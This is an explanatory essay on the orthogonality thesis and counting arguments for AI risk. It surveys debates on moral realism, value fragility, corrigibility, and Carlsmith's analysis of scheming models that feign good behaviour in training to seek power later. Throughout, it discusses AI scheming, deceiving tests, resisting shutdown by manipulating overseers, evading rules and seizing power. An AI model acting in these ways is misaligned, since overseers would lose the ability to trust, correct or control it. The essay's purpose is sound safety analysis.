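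Dung cites a 2020 survey of professional philosophers to show that the assumptions are fairly popular. Among specialists in metaethics (the study of what morality is), 65 percent accepted or leaned toward moral realism and 41 percent toward internalism. If the two views were unrelated, about 27 percent would hold both. Dung thinks the real figure is probably lower because realists are more likely than others to reject internalism. Many internalists also claim only that moral judgments motivate people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, and they accept that other desires can outweigh this motivation. A superintelligence might not meet that condition, or it might have a stronger desire for something else, such as making paperclips.

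According to Dung, even the strongest form of ordinary internalism doesn't rule out a dangerous superintelligence. A professor of moral philosophy might give excellent ethical advice and feel no inclination to follow it. Internalists accept that such a person could exist, but they deny that the professor sincerely judges anything to be wrong, perhaps because the professor uses moral words without fully meaning them. They would say the same of a superintelligence that declares killing wrong and then turns everyone into paperclips.

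Bostrom allows that there may be moral facts that any fully rational agent would understand and act on, but intelligence in his narrow sense doesn't require full rationality. A machine could lack whatever faculty it takes to grasp moral facts and still be extremely powerful, just as Parfit's man can ignore pain on future Tuesdays and still plan superbly. Bostrom doesn't show that a machine could lack this faculty without losing other abilities, and Railton suspects it could not, citing evidence such as the cognitive deficits of psychopaths. Dung answers that Railton's evidence concerns moral *understanding*, and a superintelligence might write the best ethics papers in the world without caring about their conclusions.

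Some people may still believe that what is right must motivate every mind. Arbital lists six ways they can respond to the apparent possibility of a paperclip maximizer. They can look for a hidden flaw in the reasoning, or insist that such a machine would have a defect that made it less capable. They can refuse to call it intelligent, even if it builds Dyson spheres (vast structures that capture a star's energy). They can say it doesn't "truly understand" rightness, even if it predicts with extreme accuracy what people will say about right and wrong. They can become nihilists, because they think a true moral argument would persuade every mind and no argument persuades this machine. Or they can give up the belief. Only a hidden flaw in the reasoning or a real loss of ability would make anyone safer, and the belief alone gives no reason to expect either.

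Other philosophers have asked whether a machine might reason its way to good values. In *Superintelligence as superethical*, Petersen (2016) is hopeful. In *Machines learning values*, however, Petersen (2020) says that judging one supposedly final value against another seems to require some further standard. A machine with a settled final goal already has that goal as its standard, so the hope seems best founded for machines whose goals are still unsettled when they become able to reason about them. In *Superintelligence does not imply benevolence*, Fox and Shulman (2010) considered three other routes: an AI might find kindness useful, keep a kind disposition it already had, or come to value human welfare for its own sake. They concluded that each was insufficient, or unlikely unless people deliberately designed for it.

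### Two meanings of "intelligence"

A different objection is that the usual argument for AI risk changes the meaning of "intelligence" halfway through. The philosophers Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, reconstruct that argument roughly as follows:

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and people could not control it.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
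3. So superintelligent AI poses an existential risk to humanity.

Müller and Cannon think the first premise is about general intelligence, which covers the whole range of human mental abilities, including ethical reasoning. The second is about instrumental intelligence, the ability to achieve whatever goals one has. The conclusion doesn't follow if the premises use different meanings of intelligence, and they argue that at least one premise is false if both use the same meaning. They still accept that badly designed or badly used AI could do very serious damage.

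Häggström replies that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. A machine becomes dangerous by being extremely good at achieving its goals, and instrumental intelligence is that ability. He finds it hard to name any part of intelligence that couldn't serve some goal.

Müller and Cannon challenge their opponents to say whether a superintelligence would be unable to reflect on its goals, be able but unwilling to, reflect on them without ever revising them, or revise them without acting on the new ones. Häggström rejects the first possibility because a superintelligence can by definition think about anything people can. He rejects the last because an AI's goals are whatever it acts to achieve. He expects a superintelligence to reflect on its final goals sometimes, though he is unsure how often, and to change them rarely.

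His reason, which also underlies Yudkowsky's Gandhi example, is that an agent judges a new goal by the goal it already has. The exceptions involve other agents. For example, a more powerful AI might threaten to destroy a paperclip maximizer and every paperclip it finds, but offer to maintain a heap of $10^{17}$ paperclips if the maximizer adopts the goal of preserving ecosystems. The maximizer would agree because accepting would leave more paperclips than refusing.

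Müller and Cannon also imagine a superintelligence whose goal is to win at the board game Go. Defenders of the risk argument readily suppose that it could realize that it can't win if someone turns it off, or that killing all humans would improve its chances. Müller and Cannon ask why it could not also realize that killing all humans has negative utility, or that keeping a promise is better than breaking it. Allowing it the first kind of thought but not the second looks arbitrary.

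Häggström answers that the machine could consider all of these thoughts, but that intelligence also involves rejecting false ones, such as the thought that the moon is made of green cheese. The claim that killing everyone has negative utility is false, other things being equal, if "negative utility" means "fewer games won". If it means "more violations of the Ten Commandments", the machine could see that the claim is true and still have no reason to care. The thought would change its behavior only if there were moral truths that motivate any mind able to understand them.

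So this objection needs the Tall Order as well. Häggström admits that his own case is partly circular, because he assumes that a stable final goal like paperclips is possible, and the Tall Order would make it impossible. But the ability to examine a goal doesn't by itself supply a reason to replace it, and Müller and Cannon's argument needs such a reason. Häggström doubts the Tall Order without ruling it out, so he thinks it lowers the probability of catastrophe but not to zero. In *Challenges to the Omohundro–Bostrom framework for AI motivations* (2018), he had earlier surveyed four challenges, including moral realism, and likewise found the criticisms "far from conclusive".

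### The cost of carrying a goal

In the comments on Arbital, Christiano suggests several ways, unrelated to morality, in which some goals might make an agent less efficient than its rivals. He worries, for example, that systems that aim only to spread might arise among a powerful agent's own internal processes, and that suppressing them might take constant effort. An agent with very simple values might put less effort into suppressing them and let competition change its character.

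Some useful algorithms may work by optimizing what the agent senses, such as a reward signal. Adapting them to pursue a goal in the outside world might then use up a fixed share of the agent's resources.

In Christiano's last example, orthogonality seems to require that very large computations inside an agent can be nearly independent of its goals, as when the same physics calculation serves a paperclip maximizer or a hospital. But perhaps behavior at some middle level has to reflect the goal. If so, an agent with a complicated goal must do at least slightly more work than one with a simple goal. It could store the goal indirectly, like a person who wants "whatever is written in the envelope over there", but even the pointer might take more space than the simplest goals do.

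He claims only that nobody understands such agents well enough to be confident that the drawbacks are negligible, not that any of these possibilities is true.

How much would a small cost matter? Yudkowsky asked whether an AI with human values that was 95 percent as efficient as its rivals would be at a serious disadvantage. Christiano answered with a toy model in which two projects race and the more productive one takes over the world. Each project's productivity varies randomly, typically by a factor of two, so its logarithm follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of $\ln 2$. A project with a 5 percent handicap then comes out ahead with probability

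$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\ln 0.95}{\sqrt{2}\,\ln 2}\right)\approx\Phi(-0.052)\approx 0.48,$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the chance that a standard bell-curve variable falls below $x$. Luck matters far more than the handicap, and Christiano called the loss "regrettable but far from catastrophic".

He added that the handicap matters more if luck averages out over time. If the race has many independent rounds whose effects multiply, the handicapped project's chance of being ahead falls to about 30 percent after 100 rounds and about 5 percent after 1,000. How much a small inefficiency matters in practice therefore depends on whether one early contest settles the future or competition goes on indefinitely.

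### Competition between agents

The April 2026 essay on selection pressure assumes a long competition between agents. It argues that an agent that wants paperclips has to keep translating "paperclip", a rough human concept, into the terms of its improving understanding of physics. Rivals that value intelligence and power for their own sake don't have to do this work, so they should win in the end. The essay does not claim that the winners would be kind to humans.

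Critics responded that a claim about which minds competition favors doesn't contradict one about which minds someone could design. They are right about the essay's main conclusion, but their response doesn't settle its point about translating goals. If keeping a goal took a lot of unavoidable extra work, that would count against the strong thesis. But the essay doesn't estimate how much work translation takes, and an AI that cared about people would have to do it too, since "person" is surely no easier to translate into physics than "paperclip".

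A single AI might also defeat its rivals early and face no more competition. The essay answers that staying in control forever would be very demanding, so even the winner would have to keep becoming more intelligent. That seems plausible, but the winner could pursue intelligence as a means of protecting its paperclips.

Competition could also lead agents to change their goals on purpose. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, imagine a paperclip maximizer that expects its programmers to switch it off. It could promise to respect their wishes, but they would expect it to break the promise once it was safe. So it rewrites its goals to give their wishes and paperclips equal weight, and makes its code easier to inspect so that they can verify the change. This serves its original goal, because it would make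 no paperclips if it were switched off. Because its goals have changed, it does not want to turn everyone into paperclips even when it later becomes powerful enough to do so.

Such a change is worthwhile only if the AI expects it to serve its old goals better, usually because other agents will then treat it better. Those agents must be able to observe its goals at least partly. Miller and colleagues think the thesis applies in full to an AI far more powerful than everyone else. An AI with a few powerful neighbors would probably change its goals somewhat. They expect AIs in intense competition with equals to abandon nearly all of their original goals and converge on almost the same ones, which would help them survive and influence each other.

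They argue that this violates the thesis because how an agent rewrites its goals would depend on its intelligence. But they dispute only the claim that nearly every combination of intelligence and goal is possible in *every* environment. A paperclip maximizer without powerful neighbors could still keep its goal, which is enough for the possibility claim.

### Does intelligence need human-like values?

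Francis Heylighen's *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* is more optimistic about today's AI. Its argument starts from the frame problem, the difficulty of deciding which of countless facts and consequences deserve attention. Even in chess, with about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns, there are about $4 \times 10^{88}$ sequences of moves, more than the number of particles in the universe. That is too many to check, and real life is far more complicated.

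According to Heylighen, living things cope with the world because evolution gave them values that direct their attention. An animal, for example, spits out a bitter berry without working out whether it is poisonous. He argues that language models acquire a substitute from human writing, absorbing human values along with knowledge as they learn which continuations of a text are plausible. If someone asks a model to design a system that makes as many paperclips as possible, it won't propose human flesh as a raw material. He concludes that the orthogonality thesis doesn't apply to language models, and that a machine devoted to a single goal would be unable to sort through the possibilities.

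An intelligent agent needs some way to tell what is relevant, but relevance depends on the goal. A paperclip maximizer needs to notice iron ore and people who might switch it off, and it could learn to notice them because doing so leads to more paperclips. Chess programs with no values beyond winning beat the best human players by examining only promising lines of play. Heylighen acknowledges that such shortcuts exist but doubts that they carry over from one kind of problem to another.

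Dung, however, offers some evidence that high intelligence is compatible with many different goals. In reinforcement learning, developers train a system to earn as much reward as possible, and they can reward almost anything, as long as the reward comes often enough for the system to learn from it. Some game-playing systems have learned to circle endlessly, collecting points, instead of playing the game as intended. If the reward counts as the system's goal, which is debatable, then skill and goals vary separately in these systems. Dung admits that it is an open question whether a wide variety of rewards could also produce the broad abilities of a superintelligence.

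Heylighen's discussion of safety is in tension with his conclusion. He says that developers must train language models to refuse requests for bomb-making instructions or blackmail notes. If good values came with knowledge, this extra training would hardly be necessary. His argument better supports expecting models trained on human writing to pick up many human values than thinking other combinations of knowledge and values are impossible.

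### Would smarter minds have simpler goals?

An AI that started out with human values might lose them as it became more intelligent. In 2024 the AI researcher Richard Ngo explored the idea that intelligence works partly by compression, as when a few laws of motion replace a long list of observations. If a mind compresses its goals along with its beliefs, its goals may become simpler as it gets smarter. The simplest goals might be something like filling the universe with copies of one tiny pattern that means nothing to people.

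Ngo replaced the claim about compression with one about organization, because a mind that kept only its most compressed knowledge would waste time working everything out again. In the new version, a mind keeps its detailed knowledge but comes to organize it under simple principles that explain the rest. A park ranger who learns about evolution, for example, still remembers the facts about the park's animals, but now has a few principles that organize them. Ngo thinks this happens to goals too. An agent with many conflicting goals will keep meeting cases they don't settle, and will look for principles that do, much as moral philosophers try to replace a list of duties with a single theory.

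One critic objected that shortening a goal's description doesn't make the goal simpler. An AI that has to pick 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 from the first ten numbers may learn the concept of evenness, which lets it store its goal as "pick an even number". It will still accept exactly the same numbers.

Ngo replied that goals don't always survive a change of concepts so neatly. Someone who wanted to reach the edge of the earth and then learned that the earth is round could keep that goal only by imagining a whole false physics to go with it. They would more naturally adopt a simple replacement, such as going to the poles or into space. A goal involving air raises a milder version of the problem, because an agent that learns air is a mixture of gases has to decide which other mixtures count as air.

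Both seem right about their own examples. The number-picking AI had a clear goal and found a better way to write it down, while the explorer's goal rested on a mistake. Human values may contain some of each, and the argument doesn't determine how much. Another commenter pointed out that more intelligent animals seem to have more complicated goals. A dog wants more kinds of things than a single-celled paramecium does, and mathematicians want to prove theorems that most people can't understand. Better concepts may make new goals possible as well as simplify old ones.

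Ngo doesn't regard this as a refutation of the orthogonality thesis, which he takes to be about possible agents, not likely ones. But he does reject the claim that intelligence and goals are independent. If they were, he notes, superintelligences would be as likely as people to have goals involving confused ideas such as phlogiston, a substance that chemists once believed was released in burning. That is hard to believe, so an agent's intelligence must be some evidence about its goals.

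### Which goals would be left?

Häggström, crediting a suggestion from Armstrong, pictures an AI's goal as a point that may move as the AI learns and reflects. The point can come to rest almost anywhere under the orthogonality thesis, but in only one place under the Moral Realism Tall Order, or perhaps a few if different actions are sometimes morally equivalent. There might also be some intermediate number of resting places, or the point might never settle.

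Even if all highly intelligent agents converged on one morality, the result might be bad for people. Häggström cites a passage in *Superintelligence* where Bostrom supposes that the true morality is to maximize pleasure. A superintelligence that followed it would convert as much matter as possible into whatever produces the most pleasure per kilogram. Human brains are inefficient at this, so it would kill everyone. Bostrom suggested a compromise in which people keep the Milky Way and the rest of the accessible universe goes to pleasure, but an AI compelled to follow the true morality would have no reason to agree.

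The other objections would restrict goals in different ways, and most of them would not favor people.

| If this is true | Goals that capable agents could or would have | What it means for people |
|---|---|---|
| Moral truths motivate every intelligent mind | One, or a few | Depends on what morality requires |
| Some goals make agents less efficient | Simple, self-spreading or sensory goals have an advantage | Complicated human values may lose out |
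| Long competition rewards intelligence and power | Mostly goals that favor intelligence or power | No special protection |
| Agents rewrite their goals to bargain | Goals that powerful neighbors will accept | Good if people are powerful and can check the AI's goals |
| Intelligence depends on values learned from human writing | Goals close to human ones | Mostly good |
| Better understanding simplifies goals | Goals that are simple in the agent's own concepts | Bad if human values are complicated |

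Christiano gives some probability to an especially bad case in which no powerful AI could keep human-friendly goals, though he doesn't think this case is the most likely. A powerful agent that retrains parts of itself might be able to check their work only against what it senses, and then only goals about its own sensory data might stay stable. In that case, contrary to the orthogonality thesis, people could not build a superintelligence that cares about them, even in principle.

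If there are several resting places, Häggström thinks the main task of AI alignment would be to find out which are good for people. Developers would then have to give the AI initial goals close enough to a good resting place that they would move toward it.

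## How does the argument go from "most goals" to a prediction about AI?

The counting argument needs three premises to get from possible goals to a forecast about the AI systems people will build:

1. Human-compatible goals are a tiny share of possible goals.
2. An advanced AI's goal will come from that space of possible goals.
3. Nothing in the way people build the AI will favor human-compatible goals strongly enough to make up for their tiny share.

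If all three premises are true, an advanced AI will probably have a goal that people can't live with. The orthogonality thesis isn't one of the premises, but it gives the third a little support because it implies that intelligence itself doesn't favor good goals.

Few people state the premises separately. Robert Miles comes close in his comment about hitting a target in an enormous space. He assumes that only a tiny share of possible goals are good, describes building an AI as sampling, and leaves it to optimists to show that something favors good goals.

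Katja Grace's *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022) reconstructs the usual argument in more detail before criticizing it. In her reconstruction, useful goals that would not lead to extinction seem hard to find, but it seems easy to find ones that are useful for a time and then disastrous. For example, an AI whose only goal was to maximize a company's revenue might serve the company well until it had enough power to pursue revenue in ways that blatantly harmed everyone else. And even if people can find an acceptable goal, they don't know a reliable way to give it to a machine.

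Read literally, the second premise is trivial, since any goal an AI has must be a possible one. It matters because it suggests that developers don't know which of the possible goals their AI will end up with. *Why AI alignment could be hard with modern deep learning*, on the site Cold Takes, gives a reason to think so. In deep learning, the method behind today's leading AI, developers search for a program that does a task well instead of writing one themselves, and they usually know very little about its inner workings. The essay compares this to hiring an employee, who may do good work out of belief in the company or because the daily routine is pleasant. But a search for a program that does the task well isn't a random choice, so the argument depends mostly on the third premise.

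### Fragile values and red barns

Yudkowsky gave the best-known argument that only a tiny share of possible goals would lead to a good future in *Value is Fragile* (2009). He writes that a future "will contain almost nothing of worth" unless the goals that shape it inherit human morality reliably and in detail. Human values have many parts, and he thinks that losing any one of several would ruin everything. His main example is boredom. A mind with nearly all our values but no desire for novelty might find one excellent experience and replay it forever. Another mind might want the *feeling* of helping a friend or making a discovery, and not care whether it had really done either.

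He would be happy with a galaxy of strange and varied beings whose pleasures he couldn't understand. But he thinks that wanting such a galaxy is itself a human value that most minds would not share. He says the "vast majority" of possible goal-maximizers would explore only while exploring helped them achieve their goals, and then repeat the best thing they had found.

Yudkowsky and Soares make a different argument in *Why would an AI steer toward anything other than what it was...*, on If Anyone Builds It. They say a trained AI might want something its developers never intended because "there are many ways to perform well in training." Suppose you train an AI to paint your barn red. It might end up liking smooth, regular arm movements, bright colors, your approving looks, or some mixture of these and other things. Any of them would get the barn painted, so you can't tell from the red barn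 what the AI would do if it became much smarter.

Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to evolution, which "trained" people to reproduce without making most of them want as many children as possible. They once asked people online to imagine paying a dollar so that a million children would each be born with one of their chromosomes, which is genetically equivalent to having about 21,739 children of one's own. About 49 percent of more than 1,500 respondents turned it down. Yudkowsky and Soares say not to take the poll too seriously, since the offer came from "a shady superbeing" and the respondents were hardly typical. The poll still illustrates how a process can select strongly for one thing and produce creatures that want something else.

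The barn argument is better than Miles's because its count includes only the goals that would pass training. On this argument, training does rule out a great many goals, but many bad ones remain.

### Three targets

The share of possible goals that count as good depends on what the goals have to be good enough for. Writers on this subject use at least three different standards.

The most demanding target is an AI that shares human values so exactly that people could let it run the universe with no way of stopping it. Yudkowsky calls this a "Sovereign". A less demanding target is a human-compatible AI, which only has to leave people alive and well, as people with different values manage to do with each other. The last target is an AI that defers to people, which means it follows their instructions safely and lets them correct it or shut it down. Yudkowsky calls this "corrigible".

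In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who was about to join the AI company Anthropic, argues that developers should aim for deference, and that deference tolerates much more error than shared values do. An AI that wants to shape the long-term future has to want the right future, whereas a deferential AI needs motives that apply to its own actions. Before acting, it checks whether the action follows its instructions, much as an honest person avoids telling a lie without trying to minimize the number of lies in the universe. Its inner workings might be quite alien, but image classifiers are reliable enough for many practical uses even though they make mistakes no person would make.

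An AI could meet one of these targets and miss another. Carlsmith points out that an AI with perfect long-term values might well take over the world, because it would expect to run the world better than we do. That AI would share our values but not defer to us. A deferential AI might have no preferences about the future, and could do terrible harm if the wrong person gave it instructions. So even a sound argument that few goals match human values would not show that few goals are human-compatible, or that deference is rare. Some ways of counting leave out deference. Tarsney's cube, for instance, describes a goal by the value it gives to each outcome, whereas deference is a way of choosing actions.

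As Carlsmith understands them, Yudkowsky and Soares agree that deference is the better aim for now but expect the attempt to fail. People will want some AIs to pursue long-term results, and an AI strongly motivated to achieve one will tend to find ways around the rules. For example, an AI made unwilling to lie may find a way to seize power without technically lying. Carlsmith thinks developers can reduce this danger by limiting the AI's opportunities as well as shaping its motives, but he still calls it "extremely dangerous" to rely on smarter-than-human machines with alien drives to turn down power.

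### Are small differences harmless?

Grace objects that an AI's values don't have to match ours exactly. People would probably still disagree somewhat after thinking about their values for as long as they liked, and even one person might reach different conclusions depending on how the thinking went. Human values therefore span a region rather than a single point. A future decided by an AI with values inside that region would be no worse, on average, than one decided by other people. A larger region around it contains values whose owners behave acceptably because it is in their interest, as many bad people do, though the larger region is probably smaller for very capable machines.

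So developers have to get close enough, and Grace thinks they might. She compares values to faces, which are fragile in the sense that a face without a nose looks badly wrong. Yet a program that has learned from many photographs of faces almost never leaves out the nose. A child drawing from memory might, just as someone writing down human values from memory might leave out boredom. Grace suspects that writing values down seemed closer to the plan in 2009. Her argument doesn't cover an AI that only pretends to have the values its developers want, since its real values could be almost anything.

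Defenders of fragility answer that a superintelligence would optimize for its values much harder than anyone optimizes a picture of a face. Carlsmith sets out the reasoning in an earlier essay. A slightly wrong goal may match the right one in all familiar cases, but a very powerful agent searches a far larger range of possibilities, including strange ones where the two goals differ. The option that scores highest on the slightly wrong goal may then score no better on the right goal than an option chosen at random. Yudkowsky and Soares say something similar in *What about the experimental result suggesting good behaviors correlate?*, on If Anyone Builds It. An AI's inner sense of "goodness" might give too much weight to social consensus and too little to uncomfortable truths, and they doubt the result would be good if a superintelligence optimized hard for it.

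A little mathematics shows that hard optimization doesn't magnify every error. *On the fragility of values*, an online essay, considers an AI that maximizes human values *U* plus some unrelated extra *W*. Suppose *W* is always between 0 and 1. Let *a* be the best possible world by human values and *b* the world the AI chooses. The AI prefers *b*, or is at least indifferent, so

$$U(b)+W(b)\;\ge\;U(a)+W(a),\qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad U(b)\;\ge\;U(a)-1.$$

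However powerful the AI is, its odd taste deprives people of at most one unit of value, which is little if good worlds are worth thousands. The loss has no such limit when a goal leaves something out. If a good life needs both pleasure and novelty, an AI that values only pleasure may let novelty fall to zero. Novelty might also survive by accident. One response to the essay was that people produce a great deal of carbon dioxide without trying to maximize it. But the AI would have no reason to protect whatever its goal omits. The essay concludes that values are fragile while someone is trying to define them and fairly robust afterward.

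Grace and Yudkowsky can therefore both be right, because Grace is thinking of small inaccuracies in a goal that has all its parts, while Yudkowsky is thinking of a goal with parts missing. Nobody has shown which kind of error training will mostly produce in a superintelligence.

Carlsmith raises another difficulty for the argument from extreme optimization. If even a tiny difference in values can be harmful, then most humans would seem to be unsafe too. Some of his friends would accept a universe of endlessly repeated bliss, or of happy people who had lost touch with reality, which are Yudkowsky's own examples of worthless futures. If we would trust such people with the future anyway, then some differences in values must be tolerable, and an AI's might be among them. In the essay on deference, Carlsmith accepts for the sake of argument that value is fragile when an agent pursues long-term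 goals extremely hard. Fragility is then a good reason to think that few goals are safe for an AI with unlimited power, but a weaker reason to think so for an AI that people can still correct.

### Counting schemers

The most careful counting argument about trained AI concerns schemers, models that behave well in training to achieve some later goal of their own. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) examines whether training will produce schemers and concentrates on those whose immediate aim is power.

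Carlsmith's *Arguments for/against scheming that focus on the final properties of the model*, part of the report, uses the example of a model that earns reward by collecting gold coins. Training scores the model over a limited time, called an "episode". A model that isn't scheming needs a fairly specific goal to score well. It has to want gold coins in the episode, something that nearly always comes with them, or the reward itself. A schemer could want paperclips, staples or happiness over all of future time, as long as it sees that collecting coins now will help it get power later. Many more schemer goals than non-schemer goals therefore lead to high scores.

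In what Carlsmith calls the strict counting argument, it follows that, other things equal, gradient descent will probably produce a schemer. He doesn't accept this. The inference treats gradient descent as equally likely to pick any of the high-scoring models, as though the two kinds did not differ in any way that matters to training. They might well differ. He compares it to guessing where a man called Bob went for dinner in a town with ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one. If every restaurant is equally likely, he probably ate Chinese food. But Bob may simply like Mexican food better, and then the number of Chinese restaurants hardly matters. Someone who doesn't know his tastes might reasonably spread their guesses over cuisines instead of restaurants. (Giving equal chances to whatever one can't tell apart is the principle of indifference, and here it yields two answers.)

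Carlsmith does accept a looser version, the hazy counting argument. There seem to be "lots of ways" for a model to end up as a schemer and still score well, so without a strong reason to think training will avoid schemers, the possibility deserves substantial weight. The number of goals still matters in this version, because scheming could follow from almost any long-term goal. Without a special reason, Carlsmith wouldn't take seriously the possibility that a model plays along in training because it wants the lab's staff to get raises, since that requires one peculiar goal.

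He calls the hazy argument "unprincipled and informal", and wonders whether scheming seems plausible to him partly because he has spent so much time around people who worry about it. Critics reply that the hazy version still implicitly relies on spreading probability roughly evenly over goals. That criticism seems fair, and it means the argument can't establish how much weight is "substantial", though it still gives a reason not to dismiss scheming out of hand.

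In *Summing up*, the report's overall assessment, Carlsmith puts the chance of substantial scheming at about 25 percent. The estimate is for a somewhat better-than-human model that pursues goals coherently, understands its own situation, and comes from standard training on long real-world tasks. He says it is a gut estimate, not a calculation. It also reflects his doubts about whether scheming would work, since training might keep changing a schemer's goals, or the schemer might never gain power. Schemer goals seem "scarily common" to him among possible goals, and if he took the count literally, he would be almost certain of scheming. But scheming also seems to him a rather specific explanation for any particular model's good behavior.

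### Cars, proteins and tigers

Carlsmith argues that counting arguments go wrong by neglecting selection, meaning whatever makes some possibilities much more likely than their numbers suggest. In an example he credits to Ben Garfinkel, almost every arrangement of car parts fails to be a car, but factories routinely build cars. He also uses his own name as an example. Hardly anyone is called Joseph Carlsmith, so you should think it very unlikely that someone you haven't met has that name, but you should believe them if they introduce themselves that way.

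Training can select powerfully too. Carlsmith gives a made-up example in which there are $2^{100}$ schemer goals for every non-schemer goal. If each step of gradient descent could halve that ratio, a hundred steps would bring it down to one to one. He has heard informally that training a very large model may take more than a million steps.

In *Counting Arguments and AI*, SE Gyges compares the forecast of AI doom to creationist arithmetic. Creationists calculate that the chance of a working protein forming at random is something such as one in $10^{77}$ or $10^{150}$, and conclude that evolution is impossible. They leave out natural selection, which keeps the useful random mutations, so improvements accumulate. Working designs also resemble each other. The proteins we use to see red and green are about 96 percent alike, so evolving one from the other is far easier than evolving either from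 scratch. Gyges argues that AI developers likewise start from existing systems and enormous amounts of human writing, and search for things people want.

Gyges is right that the size of a space doesn't by itself make anything in it unlikely, but the essay is less fair to Yudkowsky and Soares. They write in their book that a mature AI's preferences are "vanishingly unlikely" to match ours. Gyges reads the phrase as a technical term for a probability of practically zero, which would make sense only if goals were drawn at random. But the phrase is also ordinary emphasis, and their barn argument is about goals that survive training. The comparison with evolution also helps them in one respect. Natural selection produced superb eyes, because animals that saw better left more offspring, but it didn't produce people who want as many offspring as possible.

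Christiano has suggested that animal breeding is a closer comparison to AI training than natural selection is, because developers choose what to select for. If breeders selected people for friendliness and willingness to accept correction, he thinks the people they bred would quite likely be friendly and correctable, at least within the current range of human behavior. Breeding might stop working very far beyond current human abilities.

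A defender of Yudkowsky and Soares's book answered with the example of tigers, which are bright orange. Deer don't see orange well, so tigers evolved to be hard for deer to spot but remained conspicuous to us. Selection shapes the traits that affect what gets selected, and other traits may turn out any way at all. Breeders selected pugs and bulldogs for flat faces, and the dogs also ended up with breathing problems.

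The tiger example also shows that the car example leaves out faults a factory's tests can miss. A factory can check whether a car runs, but a short test drive won't reveal a part that will fail in ten years, and building more cars that pass the same test won't improve the part. Carlsmith's hundred steps have the same limitation. They help only if they remove a larger share of schemer goals than of other goals, because a step that halves both leaves the ratio at $2^{100}$ to one.

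Carlsmith gives reasons to expect training to work against schemers. A schemer has to work out that it should play along and keep checking for a chance to stop playing along, and this extra reasoning may lower its performance. Before a model understands that it is in training, a long-term goal will also sometimes lead it to give up reward, and gradient descent will then push against that goal. Developers might increase both effects, for example by putting the model under time pressure. The size of these effects is an empirical question that counting goals cannot settle.

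### One good goal among 1,024

Suppose an AI could have any of 1,024 goals, and only one of them is human-compatible. Training eliminates 1,000 of the others, because an AI with any of those goals would have behaved differently. It can't eliminate the remaining 23 bad goals, because they lead to exactly the same behavior in training as the human-compatible one.

If every goal was equally likely at the start, training has raised the chance of the good one from 1 in 1,024 to 1 in 24, or about 4 percent. Training has eliminated nearly 98 percent of the bad goals, but the AI still probably has a bad one, and more training of the same kind won't help.

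Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in light of evidence, explains why. Let *G* be the possibility that the AI has the good goal, *B* the possibility that it has some particular bad goal, and *D* what the AI did in training. Then

$$\frac{P(G\mid D)}{P(B\mid D)}=\frac{P(D\mid G)}{P(D\mid B)}\times\frac{P(G)}{P(B)}.$$

The last fraction is the odds before training, and the middle one compares how likely the AI's behavior is under each of the two goals. Suppose some result is twice as likely from an AI with the good goal as from one with any of the bad goals. Ten independent results like that multiply the odds by $2^{10}$, or 1,024, which turns 1 to 1,023 into roughly even odds. Ten more make the good goal about 99.9 percent likely. Enough evidence of this kind can make the good goal likely however small its starting share, as long as that share isn't zero. But when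 two goals lead to the same behavior, the middle fraction is 1, so observing more of that behavior doesn't change the odds between them.

The relative odds of the 24 remaining goals are therefore the same as they were at the start. They depend on the training method's inductive bias, which is its tendency to arrive at some goals more readily than others that fit the data equally well. The method may not favor all 24 equally, and different biases can give very different results.

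| How likely the good goal is at the start, compared with each bad goal | Chance of the good goal before training | Chance after training |
|---|---|---|
| One tenth as likely | 0.01% | 0.4% |
| Equally likely | 0.1% | 4% |
| 23 times as likely | 2.2% | 50% |
| 100 times as likely | 8.9% | 81% |

Someone who looked only at the starting share in the bottom row would have given the good goal less than a 9 percent chance. Grace would presumably expect a result like the one in that row, if an AI trained on human examples picks up human values as easily as it learns faces. Yudkowsky and Soares would expect a result nearer the top of the table, because they think gradient descent favors complex, weird and unintended preferences.

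The answer doesn't depend on the size of the original space. If there had been another million bad goals and training had eliminated them too, the last column would be the same. Pessimists therefore can't support their case with the vast number of possible goals, nor can optimists with the number that training rules out. Both sides have to argue about which bad goals survive and how readily training arrives at each.

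New evidence can still help if it distinguishes between the remaining goals. Yudkowsky and Soares write in *Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, on If Anyone Builds It, that an AI that deeply wants to help and one with stranger drives would both be helpful in typical situations, so people have to look at unusual ones. Suppose developers find an unusual situation in which 20 of the 23 bad goals would lead to different behavior, and the AI behaves well in it. Four goals remain, and if they were equally likely at the start, the chance of the good one is now 25 percent. Schemers are harder to rule out this way, because a schemer that recognizes a test will behave well in it for the same reason it behaved well in training. The developers would need a test it doesn't recognize, or some way to look inside the model.

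## What can "most goals" mean when there are infinitely many?

The example with 1,024 goals used a finite list, but there seem to be infinitely many possible goals. Carlsmith admits in a footnote that the space of goals isn't well defined, and that "counting" goals is loose talk for measuring them. So anyone who says that most goals are bad for people has to choose a measure first.

### Infinite lists have no majority

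Whether most whole numbers are odd depends on the order in which you list them. In the usual order, 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on, half are odd. If you instead repeat a pattern of two odd numbers and then an even one (1, 3, 2, 5, 7, 4, 9, 11, 6 and so on), two thirds of the list is odd, even though every whole number still appears exactly once.

The same trick works on goals. For any whole number *n*, an AI might want to make at least *n* paperclips whatever happens to people, or to make at least *n* paperclips while keeping everyone alive and well. There are infinitely many goals of each kind. You could list all these goals in an order where 999 in every 1,000 are dangerous, or in another order where 999 in every 1,000 are harmless.

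Giving every goal the same probability doesn't help, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probability and Induction* explains. Suppose a die has infinitely many faces. If every face had the same probability above zero, the probabilities would add up to infinity. If every face had probability zero, they would add up to zero. Probabilities have to add up to 1, so some faces must be more likely than others, but we can't work out which ones from the list of faces alone.

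Quantities that vary continuously, such as a length between 0 and 1 foot, seem more promising. Each exact length can have probability zero while ranges of lengths have positive probabilities. Giving equal ranges equal probabilities seems natural, but two ranges can be equal under one description of the quantity and unequal under another.

### Chords and cubes

Under the principle of indifference, we give possibilities equal probability when we have no reason to favor any of them. The economist John Maynard Keynes gave it that name in 1921, although he had doubts about it. It works well in simple cases. If a prize is behind one of three doors and you know nothing else, there is no reason to doubt that your chance of picking the right door is 1/3, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability*.

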